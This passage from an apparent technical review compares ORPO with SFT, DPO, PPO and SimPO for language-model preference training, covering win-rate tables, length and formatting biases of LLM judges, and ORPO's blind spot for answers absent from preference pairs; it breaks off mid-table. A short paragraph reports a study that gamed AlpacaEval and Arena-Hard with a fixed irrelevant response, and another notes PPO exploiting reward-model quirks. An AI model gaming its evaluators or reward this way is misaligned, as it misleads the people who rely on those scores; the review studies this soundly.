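For the most controlled comparison, Hong and colleagues trained OPT models of three sizes with each of four methods: SFT alone, SFT plus PPO, SFT plus DPO, and ORPO. They trained separate models on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. For each dataset, they also trained a reward model, based on OPT-1.3B, for one pass through the preference pairs. The reward model scored each model's answers to the test prompts, and the answer with the higher score won. The table gives ORPO's win rate in percent, averaged over three rounds of sampling.

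| Dataset | OPT size | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO beat SFT in every comparison, which supports penalizing rejected answers. It lost to DPO at the smallest model size, roughly tied with it at the middle size and beat it at the largest. Hong and colleagues emphasize this trend and present the Phi-2 result as its continuation.

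Three model sizes, all small, are weak evidence for a trend. ORPO's margin over SFT was smallest at 1.3B on both datasets, so ORPO does not simply get better with scale. The DPO runs may have gone worse at that size, since β and the learning rate were the same for every model. The standard deviations across the three rounds are about one point or less, but they reflect only the randomness in sampling answers. A second training run from a different random start could change the results more. The ORPO paper includes no model above 7B, a limit that Hong and colleagues acknowledge, and at 7B the gap to Zephyr-β is too small to show that the trend continues.

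The wins over PPO are less informative because PPO was trained and evaluated with different reward models. Training optimized the score from a smaller model, based on OPT-350M, while the evaluation used the 1.3B model. PPO can exploit quirks of the smaller model that don't raise its score under the larger one. Hong and colleagues attribute PPO's low scores partly to this mismatch.

The scorer was trained on the same preference pairs as the models it scored. Its scores therefore measure how well each method fit the labels in that dataset, and any model that picked up a superficial pattern in the labels would score higher. People labeled the HH-RLHF pairs, so the win rates on that dataset have some connection to human preference. But Hong and colleagues don't report how often the scorer's choices matched people's on held-out pairs.

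Reward models share some of the known biases of LLM judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased? (2026)*, a study of automated judges, cites earlier evidence that reward models favor longer responses. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds no length bias in a reward model called Skywork, though it does find one in three other judges. It is unknown whether the OPT scorer had this bias, and we can't correct for it because Hong and colleagues don't report the lengths of their models' answers.

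### No test of safety

Hong and colleagues name harmful and unethical output as a reason for preference training, but they report no safety benchmark in either the March 2024 preprint or the final paper, including its appendices. The HH-RLHF win rates come closest, since that dataset covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

Those win rates mix the two qualities. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF might give a high score both to a refusal of the coffee request and to sympathetic advice for the panicking speaker. An ORPO model could beat the SFT model on 78% of prompts by refusing more harmful requests, by giving better advice, or even by giving enough better advice to outweigh a few more harmful answers. Separate results for the harmful prompts would have helped, though they would still have been reward scores rather than attack success rates.

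These results also come from different models than the ones people might use. The largest OPT model tested has 1.3 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the released Mistral models only on UltraFeedback, and did not test whether those models refuse harmful requests or wrongly refuse harmless ones.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval rewards long answers. Dubois and colleagues showed this by asking six models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. Claude 2.1's rose from 9.2% to 24.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 7.4% to 12.8%.

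Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. A logistic regression predicts each verdict from three terms:

predicted probability of a win = σ( model + length + instruction )

The model term represents the tested model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term represents how hard the prompt is. The length term is a coefficient, fitted for each model, times tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences). Tanh flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth. After the regression is fitted, the length term is set to zero and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all instructions.

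Suppose a model gives the panicking speaker an answer twice as long as the baseline's. If the model and instruction terms add up to −1.5 and the extra length contributes 0.5, the predicted probability of a win is σ(−1.0), or 27%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−1.5), or 18%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and verbose prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be due to chance. Several open models scored lower, including a Mistral model trained with DPO, which fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. An older GPT-4 with answers less than half as long rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Developers can still game the correction by cutting a model's bad answers short, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Truncating GPT-4's outputs this way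 gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, even with a safeguard against such truncation.

All of the ORPO paper's AlpacaEval scores are raw win rates, not corrected for answer length. The preprint came out a month before AlpacaEval's length correction, and the final version in November 2024 kept the same scores. An appendix to the preprint lists ten instructions for making a model answer briefly or at length, but Hong and colleagues report no results from them, and the final version drops the list. The final version prints two sample comparisons with GPT-4. An ORPO model won one and lost the other, and the longer answer won both times.

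Answer length alone is unlikely to explain why Phi-2 scored eight times as high on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO as with DPO. None of the six models that Dubois and colleagues tested tripled its raw win rate by switching from concise to verbose answers. But length could easily have created or hidden a gap of about one point between Mistral-ORPO and Zephyr-β.

### Formatting, position and the choice of judge

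Features other than length can also sway a judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of answers that should be ties. In some pairs, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other gave the same content in plain prose. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the marked-up or longer answer minus the share against it, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picks that answer. Soumik also compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, using a plain prompt and then several methods meant to reduce bias.

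| Judge | Bias toward markdown | Bias toward length | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 66.5% |

People may find markdown easier to read, which would justify a judge's preference for it. To check, Soumik had two people look at 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but the gap is wide, at 16 to 40 percentage points.

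The order of the answers mattered much less. When both answers were identical, no judge's bias toward either position exceeded 0.04, although earlier studies had found strong position effects. When the answers differ, reversing their order can still change the verdict. A common precaution is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This helped some judges on MT-Bench pairs. But it lowered agreement on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

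The judges have different biases, so no single correction will suit them all. Subtracting a bonus for length would make sense for Llama 3.3 but would be a mistake for Claude Sonnet 4. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* warns that overall agreement with people can hide such biases. In Soumik's figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o agree with people about equally often, yet one has a strong bias toward markdown and the other almost none. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which introduces software for stress-testing judges, found that no set-up was robust throughout and that small changes in formatting or wording affected the verdicts.

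Judges may also favor their own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same five systems against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large's answers had a win rate of 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was, and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. All three judges still ranked the systems in the same order. Self-preference therefore matters more when the models being compared are close in quality.

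ORPO and DPO might well produce answers that differ in formatting and length, because they put different weights on imitating the chosen answers. If UltraFeedback's chosen answers contain more bullet points, the method that copies them more faithfully will score higher with a judge biased toward bullet points. A test of single-stage training should measure formatting and length for every model and report the win rate with and without a correction for them.

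### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard today

Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length but not for formatting. Its baseline answers come from a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which today's leading models would presumably beat on most prompts, though the benchmark can still be useful for 7B models. Zhao and colleagues note that its developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations, but the prompts are mostly simple English instructions, and the judge is as old as the baseline.

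Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts selected from real users' conversations. The judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer in both orders, using a five-point scale that runs from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one win and a tie as half a win. The public files in the *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection from LMArena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, date from April and May 2025.

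*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) describes version 2.0. Its official judge is Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative, and OpenAI's o3-mini provides the baseline answers for the hard prompts. Its style control extends the regression idea from length to features such as the amount of markdown. Formatting sways people too, so the human-vote leaderboard also has a style-controlled version (LMArena, *Arena-Rank*). The 500 hard prompts consist of 253 coding tasks and 247 mathematics problems, so they are a poor guide to how well a model would advise someone panicking about a presentation.

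Yorke held two models' answers to these prompts fixed and ran the GPT-4.1 judge on them three times with identical settings. The overall score, on a simpler scale than the official one, was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie). Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2% of all prompts switched between a win and a loss. The changes largely cancelled out in the average, but the small differences that remained were enough to rank the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models under the official scoring.

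Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, so a comparison between unequal models should give more stable results. But ORPO and DPO models trained on the same data may be just as close in strength. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that judges were often inconsistent when both answers were good and similar, and that explicit criteria reduced this inconsistency.

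Changing the judge has a larger effect than repeating the run. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall score moved by 0.18 points, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts. Agreement between different judges was 0.44 to 0.55, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4.1 with itself, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judging criteria also matter, and *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) points out that benchmarks of this kind have to specify them as well as a metric. Telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, but again barely changed the overall score.

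These benchmarks can also be gamed deliberately. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a fixed response that ignored the question and got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. There is no sign that anyone gamed the ORPO results, but a high score on these benchmarks doesn't prove that an answer is coherent or even relevant.

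Unstable verdicts can affect training as well as testing. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and when two answers are almost equally good, a second round of ratings might reverse their order. ORPO would then train the model to imitate the answer it now penalizes.

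## One stage against two on equal terms

The original ORPO results don't include a fair comparison of single-stage and two-stage training at 7B. Such a comparison would train both from the same base model, on the same prompts and answers, for about the same amount of time.

Tuning effort is harder to equalize. A single-stage run needs much larger steps, so using the same learning rate for both recipes would be unfair. Each recipe should get its own search over suitable values, with a similar number of trials. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead lists a single setting for each method, with a learning rate ten times as high for ORPO as for DPO, so any difference between the resulting models could come from the loss or from the step size.

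### The same pairs in one run or two

Gorbatovski and colleagues came closest to a fair test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B only on UltraFeedback's 61,000 preference pairs. Their two-stage models had one pass of SFT on the chosen answers, then one pass of preference training on the same pairs. The SFT stage therefore added a separate period of imitation but no new text.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for the single-stage models, using one or two passes through the pairs, three learning rates and four values of λ. They tried three learning rates for the preference stage of the two-stage models, so the search favored the single-stage models, if anything.

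The table gives the results in percent, with standard errors in parentheses. "Full loss" means the SFT term plus the penalty, and "penalty alone" means the penalty without the SFT term.

| Starting point | Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SFT | 6.7 (0.43) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Base model | ORPO, full loss | 14.8 (0.71) | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| SFT model | ORPO, full loss | 13.4 (0.69) | 9.3 | 7.7 |
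| SFT model | ORPO, penalty alone | 24.1 (0.84) | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4 (0.85) | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Base model | ASFT, full loss | 14.5 (0.73) | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| SFT model | ASFT, full loss | 11.4 (0.63) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT model | ASFT, penalty alone | 16.4 (0.72) | 11.9 | 10.6 |

Single-stage ORPO more than doubled the win rate of SFT alone, so the penalty helps. But its win rate was 9.3 points lower than that of SFT followed by the penalty alone, a gap of more than eight standard errors. It was almost as far below DPO's.

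Extra computation doesn't explain the gap, since a single-stage model trained for two passes over the data used more than either two-stage model. If a forward pass again counts as one unit, each pass over the data takes three units per pair for SFT and six for ORPO. The two-stage ORPO model therefore used nine units per pair, the DPO model eleven, and the two-pass single-stage model twelve.

The two-stage ORPO model and the DPO model are about equal. ORPO's 0.7-point lead on the length-controlled win rate is within the margin of error, while DPO scored 2.2 points higher on both the raw win rate and Arena-Hard. DPO's answers may have been longer, which could explain its higher scores.

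### The cost of the SFT term

The model that went through SFT first and then trained on the full ORPO loss scored 13.4%, no better than the single-stage model and below the other two-stage models. Removing the SFT term from the second stage raised the score to 24.1%. Most of the loss in quality therefore seems to come from training the model to imitate and rank answers at the same time, whether or not an SFT stage came first.

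A chosen answer is only the better of two. Suppose the warm answer to the panicking speaker gives good advice but takes three paragraphs to get to it. The SFT term trains the model to copy the whole answer, including the slow start. The penalty trains the model to prefer the warm answer to the blunt one, and the model can generalize from that difference to write answers better than either. SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers alone produced a win rate of 6.7%, so these answers are a poor target for a model that can do better. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the scores.

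Zhao and colleagues provide some independent support. They broke preference losses down into seven components, including an added SFT loss, and tested which improved results. The method they built from the best components leaves out the SFT loss, and it raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7%. Their starting model had already been through extensive training, so the result supports dropping the SFT loss in a second stage but doesn't show that a base model can do without it.

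The test may exaggerate the single stage's disadvantage. As λ grows, the full loss approaches the penalty alone, so the choice between keeping and dropping the SFT term is partly a choice of how heavily to weight it. The best λ for the single stage was 1, the largest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, and at that value the example pair still gets more than half of its upward pull from the SFT term. A λ of 3 or 10 might have narrowed the gap.

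The learning rate searches may also have been too narrow, because the best rate in each of three setups was at the edge of its range. It was the highest rate tried for single-stage training (1e-5) and for SFT followed by the full loss (1e-6), and the lowest for the penalty alone (5e-7). The standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs, so a second run could shift every score. A nine-point gap would probably remain after wider searches and repeated runs, but it might be smaller.

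For ASFT, removing the SFT term from the second stage added 5.0 points, but the resulting two-stage model beat single-stage ASFT by only 1.9. So far, separating the two stages has shown a large benefit only for ORPO, on one model and one dataset.

### How much SFT is enough

As part of an experiment on the amount of SFT data, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether a developer could drop the SFT term and skip the SFT stage too. They trained seven SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's roughly 208,000 conversations. They then ran preference training on UltraFeedback, starting from each of these models and from the base model.

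All eight preference methods in the study did much better with some SFT than with none. With 5% to 10% of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, the models reached at least 95% of their win rate with the full dataset. Below 5%, DPO and a variant called IPO did better than the rest. Both use a reference model, which may help when the starting model has barely learned to answer.

These runs used the settings that had worked best after SFT on the full dataset. The ORPO learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the best rate for single-stage training. This put the base model at a disadvantage, so the experiment probably overstates how badly the penalty performs without SFT. Still, the penalty alone constrains only the ratio of two odds, so it does little to teach a base model to answer.

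The finding weakens the argument that ORPO is worth using because it saves computation. SFT on a tenth of UltraChat takes roughly a sixth as much computation as one pass of ORPO through UltraFeedback, or somewhat more because conversations are longer than single answers. A developer who skips SFT saves that computation but, on these results, gives up a large part of the win rate. But the 95% figure applies only to AlpacaEval. Teaching a model to handle long dialogues or refuse harmful requests may take more conversations.

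### The SimPO comparison

Two years earlier, Meng and colleagues had compared ORPO with DPO in four settings. In the two "Base" settings, they trained a base model with SFT on UltraChat and then with preference training on UltraFeedback. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started from a released chat model and trained it on new preference pairs made from its own answers. Every ORPO run started from the same SFT model as the other methods and used the full ORPO loss.

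| Setting | Win rate, SFT | Win rate, ORPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, SimPO | Arena-Hard, ORPO | Arena-Hard, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 6.2 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 26.0 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 25.8 | 32.6 |

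*Win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.*

DPO had the higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval in all four settings, though by just 0.4 points on Mistral-Base. ORPO led only on Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct, and longer answers may account for part of that lead. The DPO and ORPO versions of Mistral-Instruct had the same raw win rate on AlpacaEval, 24.9%, but correcting for length raised DPO's score and slightly lowered ORPO's, which suggests that ORPO's answers were longer. Meng and colleagues used a version of Arena-Hard that had no length correction.

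The Llama-3-Base result of 12.2% is close to the 13.4% that Gorbatovski and colleagues later found with Llama 3.1. Both come from the same recipe, which trains an SFT model further on the full ORPO loss. Meng and colleagues also included a λ of 2 in their search, twice the largest value in the later study, but this evidently didn't fix the recipe's poor performance, at least at low learning rates.

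The two papers seem to disagree about whether ORPO benefits from starting with an SFT model. Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that it helped, but give no scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues got 13.4% starting from the SFT model and 14.8% starting from the base model. Those scores are only 1.4 standard errors apart, so the SFT start made no clear difference.

One possible reason is the SFT data. Meng and colleagues used UltraChat for SFT, so their SFT model had trained on 200,000 conversations that a run from the base model would not have seen. Gorbatovski and colleagues reused UltraFeedback's chosen answers. In their experiments, UltraChat gave a better starting point, with SFT alone reaching 10.3%, compared with 6.7% for UltraFeedback. But most of that advantage disappeared after preference training with the penalty alone, which reached about 24.8% from the UltraChat start and 24.1%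 from the UltraFeedback start.

The learning rate is a more likely explanation. For preference training, Meng and colleagues searched rates from 0.3 millionths to 1 millionth and settled on a single pass through the data. If they trained the base model the same way, their learning rate was about a tenth of the rate in Gorbatovski and colleagues' single-stage runs, and the model would barely have learned to answer. Any SFT model would then have been a better starting point, and the footnote would be evidence only about an undertrained single stage.

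### What the SFT term protects

Win rates on open-ended prompts don't measure one benefit of the SFT term. Meng and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Setting | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 42.2 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 36.9 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 50.0 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
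| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 64.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

DPO and SimPO lowered accuracy considerably in most settings, by as much as 19 points for DPO on Llama-3-Instruct. ORPO lost about four points in the two Instruct settings and gained in the two Base settings. Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's better results largely to its SFT loss. The chosen and rejected solutions to a math problem may differ by a single digit, and training with a loss that depends only on the gap between them can make both less likely.

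The SFT term in ORPO's loss seems to lower its AlpacaEval win rate, but it may also preserve the model's arithmetic ability. A developer who needs both a high win rate and accurate arithmetic could train in two stages and keep a small SFT term in the second. For a team adapting a model to tasks with right answers, ORPO's lower win rate may be acceptable.

### Odds, ratios and the form of the ranking

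Gorbatovski and colleagues moved ORPO into a second stage, which let them compare its penalty with seven other preference losses. They started from Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on UltraChat and tuned each loss over six or more values of β and, in most cases, at least four learning rates.

Tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised ORPO's win rate by 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27. On a simpler task, summarizing Reddit posts with a 3B model, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. β was tuned only in two-stage models, so tuning it might also improve single-stage ORPO.

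The methods differ in how they score an answer and in whether their loss is pairwise or pointwise. Some score an answer by its odds, others by the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and SimPO by its average log probability. Pairwise losses depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, while pointwise losses push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's down separately. The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate, the mean and standard deviation across its three best settings, and its Arena-Hard score.

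| Method | Score | Ranking | Best win rate | Mean of best three | Standard deviation | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | odds | pairwise | 28.3 | 25.7 | 2.28 | 20.9 |
| IPO | ratio | pairwise | 28.2 | 27.1 | 1.00 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | log probability | pairwise | 27.7 | 27.0 | 0.65 | 21.5 |
| DPO | ratio | pairwise | 26.8 | 26.2 | 0.73 | 19.0 |
| NCA | ratio | pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 0.63 | 15.1 |
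| Cal-DPO | ratio | pointwise | 23.2 | 22.8 | 0.39 | 15.2 |
| APO-Zero | ratio | pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 0.56 | 17.3 |
| ASFT | odds | pointwise | 20.8 | 20.3 | 0.55 | 13.5 |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest difference in favor of the first group, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Using odds gave no such advantage, since ORPO came first among the pairwise methods but ASFT came last among the pointwise ones.

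Mistral 7B showed the same division. Qwen 2.5 14B also showed it on six math benchmarks that need no judge, where DPO and ORPO both averaged 32.8% and the four pointwise methods averaged about 31%. The division was weak or absent in smaller models, and at 3B the average gap in length-controlled win rate was only half a point.

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this by how the losses respond to a prompt's overall score level, since the answers to some prompts all score high and the answers to others all score low. If the scores of both answers rise by the same amount, a pairwise loss doesn't change, so it doesn't push the model toward that shift. A pointwise loss usually does change, so the model uses some of its capacity to adjust the level instead of learning harder comparisons.

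They tested the idea on very small networks trained on artificial pairs, with a bias added to half of the prompts. Pairwise losses ranked more pairs correctly when the network was medium-sized. The difference disappeared without the bias or with a large enough network. This toy result fits the pattern in the real models but doesn't prove that the same thing happens inside them.

These results mostly favor ORPO. Its ranking form is the better one, and its two-stage version performs as well as competing methods. But a developer who wants two stages anyway has no particular reason to choose the odds ratio.

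### Sensitivity to tuning

ORPO's first place in the table depends on one setting. Its best setting reached 28.3%, but the second and third best averaged 24.4%. Ranked by the mean of each method's best three settings, ORPO was last among the pairwise methods, and its spread was about three times DPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues picked each method's best setting by its score on AlpacaEval itself, which favors methods whose scores vary widely. They observe that methods with a reference model were generally more stable, although their best scores were no higher.

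Unequal tuning can also make one method look better than another. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues tried twelve combinations of SimPO's two parameters but only three values of DPO's β, the smallest being 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that the best β for DPO was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below that range. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points in the SimPO paper's Llama-3-Base setting, but by only 0.8 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' similar set-up. ORPO might therefore have trailed DPO by even more in the SimPO paper if DPO had been better tuned.

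Good settings don't carry over reliably between models or tasks. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports that the best values for small models can be very different from those for 7B or 8B models, and gives this as the reason for retuning its baselines. The best β for two-stage ORPO was 0.5 for general instructions on Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.001 for math on Qwen 2.5 7B.

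### Joint training and forgetting

There is also a theoretical argument for training on both objectives at once. A model trained on one and then the other may forget some of what it learned first. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, measured this forgetting with a weighted sum of the DPO loss on one dataset and the SFT loss on another. They proved that for some pairs of datasets, training on one and then the other never gets close to the best possible sum, however long each stage lasts. Alternating between the two at random does get close to it.

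In the proof, DPO comes first and SFT second, the reverse of the usual order. The theorem also proves only that such datasets exist, for a simplified model in which only the last layer is trained, so it shows that sequential training can fail but not that it typically does.

In experiments, Fernando and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on preference pairs from HH-RLHF and on instructions with answers by GPT-4. They divided the training between the two objectives in three proportions, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with those in the HH-RLHF test data. Models trained on one objective after the other won 57% to 66% of the comparisons. Models trained on the sum of both losses won 82% to 88%, and models trained by alternating between the objectives won 86% to 88%. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU hardly differed.

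This seems to contradict the Llama 3.1 results, where mixing the objectives lowered ORPO's score by about ten points. The SFT data probably explains much of the difference. In Fernando and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4 answers were likely better than anything in HH-RLHF, so a model that kept imitating them improved. ORPO's SFT term instead trains the model to imitate the chosen answers in the preference data, which a well-trained model can surpass. Fernando and colleagues criticize ORPO and similar methods for not allowing a different dataset for each objective.

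The theorem's result also depends on how forgetting is measured. The measure is SFT loss, which gets worse when a model moves away from its SFT answers, even if the new answers are better.

Later training also doesn't always damage what a model learned before. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on one set of preferences after another in four settings. The earlier preferences partly degraded, stayed stable or improved, depending on how the objectives were related, how strong the signal was and which objective came first. They studied two rounds of preference training rather than SFT followed by preference training, but their result is a reason not to assume that a second stage must undo the first.

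ORPO does need less compute than other kinds of joint training. Adding up two losses from separate datasets increased the running time in the Llama experiments by up to 58%. ORPO already computes the chosen answer's probability for its penalty, so the SFT term adds almost no computation.

### Other model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs with shared code on Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B. One part compared 20 preference losses at 1.5B, with five runs each, on pairs built from GSM8K's training problems. ORPO scored highest on the test problems, with 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO. The difference was not statistically significant, because its p-value of 0.013 was above the 0.0026 threshold Li set to account for the many comparisons.

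Every model in this study started from a released chat model, so the study didn't test whether ORPO can skip a separate SFT stage. Plain SFT on the reference solutions scored 54.4% in a companion experiment, so ORPO's lead over DPO may just reflect its SFT term. Li also found a bug in the ordering of the training data, and 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs, so the five runs are weaker evidence than they appear.

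The study's main lesson is that the ranking of methods can change with model size. SimPO was the worst of five offline methods at 1.5B, with 38.7%, and the best at 7B, with 85.8%, while SFT went from first to last. A β of 0.1, far below the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend, may partly explain SimPO's poor result at 1.5B, but the reversal is still a reason not to extrapolate from small models. The multi-size comparison did not include ORPO. On general tests unrelated to the training problems, the trained models at 1.5B differed by less than half a point.

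Only one well-controlled experiment compares one-stage with two-stage training, and it used an 8-billion-parameter model. No comparable experiment exists for a 70-billion-parameter model, where the memory savings would matter most.

### The case for a single stage

The first argument for a single stage is that it can take less computation. One pass of ORPO from the base model takes six units of computation per pair, a third less than the nine needed for SFT followed by the penalty on the same data. This advantage disappears if the single stage needs two passes to reach its best results.

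A second argument for a single stage is that small teams often have preference pairs but no separate demonstrations. The Llama 3.1 experiment largely rebuts this. Its SFT stage used only the chosen answers from the pairs, so two stages don't require more data than one. The question remains open for teams with only one or two thousand pairs. ORPO's penalty did relatively poorly after very little SFT, and an SFT term inside the loss might help in that case.

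One run is also simpler to tune than two. A single-stage developer chooses a learning rate, a λ and a number of passes, and doesn't have to decide when to stop SFT. But a two-stage developer can make one SFT model and reuse it for every trial of the second stage. Ten trials then take 63 units per pair, compared with 60 for ten single-stage runs of one pass and 120 for ten runs of two passes.

The single stage makes most sense for someone who can do only one or two training runs, cares about keeping skills such as arithmetic, and can accept a lower win rate. Someone with time for a short SFT stage can follow it with a second run that uses ORPO's penalty without the SFT term, which keeps ORPO's low memory use.

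## What is lost without a reward model

A reward model can score any answer, including one that nobody has labeled. In RLHF with PPO, the language model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them, so the language model can learn from its own mistakes. ORPO trains the language model on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it does not directly penalize mistakes that appear in none of those pairs.

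### A bad answer outside the pairs

Suppose the model sometimes gives the panicking speaker a third answer, which is very sympathetic and recommends calling in sick. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each answer is a single token and that the model gives only these three. It gives the warm answer 50% of the time, the blunt one 30% and the sick-day answer 20%.

The preference pair contains only the warm and blunt answers. If training moves 20 percentage points of probability from the blunt answer to the sick-day answer, the SFT term stays at 0.693, because the warm answer is as probable as before. The penalty drops from 0.357 to 0.105, because the rejected blunt answer is less probable. The ORPO loss therefore improves, although the model now gives the sick-day answer, its worst, 40% of the time.

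If a reward model scores the three answers 2, 1 and −1, the same change lowers the average score from 1.1 to 0.7, so reinforcement learning would push the model in the opposite direction. Reinforcement learning makes answers more likely if they score above the model's current average and less likely if they score below it. Before the change, the sick-day answer is 2.1 below average and the blunt one only 0.1 below. Multiplying these gaps by how often the model gives each answer yields a downward pressure of 0.42 on the sick-day answer and 0.03 on the blunt one. The pressure from ORPO's penalty is nearly the reverse, at 0.03 on the sick-day answer and 0.48 on the blunt one.

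ORPO's SFT term does lower the probability of the sick-day answer, since any probability the warm answer gains has to come from the others. But each of them loses the same fraction of its probability, including any excellent answer missing from the data. A real model may also generalize from other pairs, so if their rejected answers recommend dodging responsibilities, the sick-day answer may become less likely too, though the loss doesn't guarantee this.

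Theorists call this a problem of *coverage*. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem about the data a method needs to reach the best possible model. DPO and similar methods need data that covers the answers of every model that training might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs data that covers only the best model's answers. Coverage is measured by the ratio of an answer's probability under the model to its frequency in the data, averaged over the model's answers. If 1% of the collected answers recommend a sick day, a model that always recommends one has a ratio of 100. If none do, the ratio is infinite and the theorem's guarantee fails.

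The reasoning behind the theorem applies to ORPO, though the theorem doesn't name it, because the model can't learn directly from answers missing from its fixed dataset. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a reward model scores unfamiliar answers correctly. A reward model usually learns from the same kind of pairs, so its score for the sick-day answer is an extrapolation.

### When the reward model is wrong

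A sympathetic tone might fool a reward model into giving the sick-day answer a 4. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(score/β). If the reference model has the original probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sick-day answer ends up with these:

| Score for the sick-day answer | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
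| −1 (correct) | 1.6% | 11.4% |
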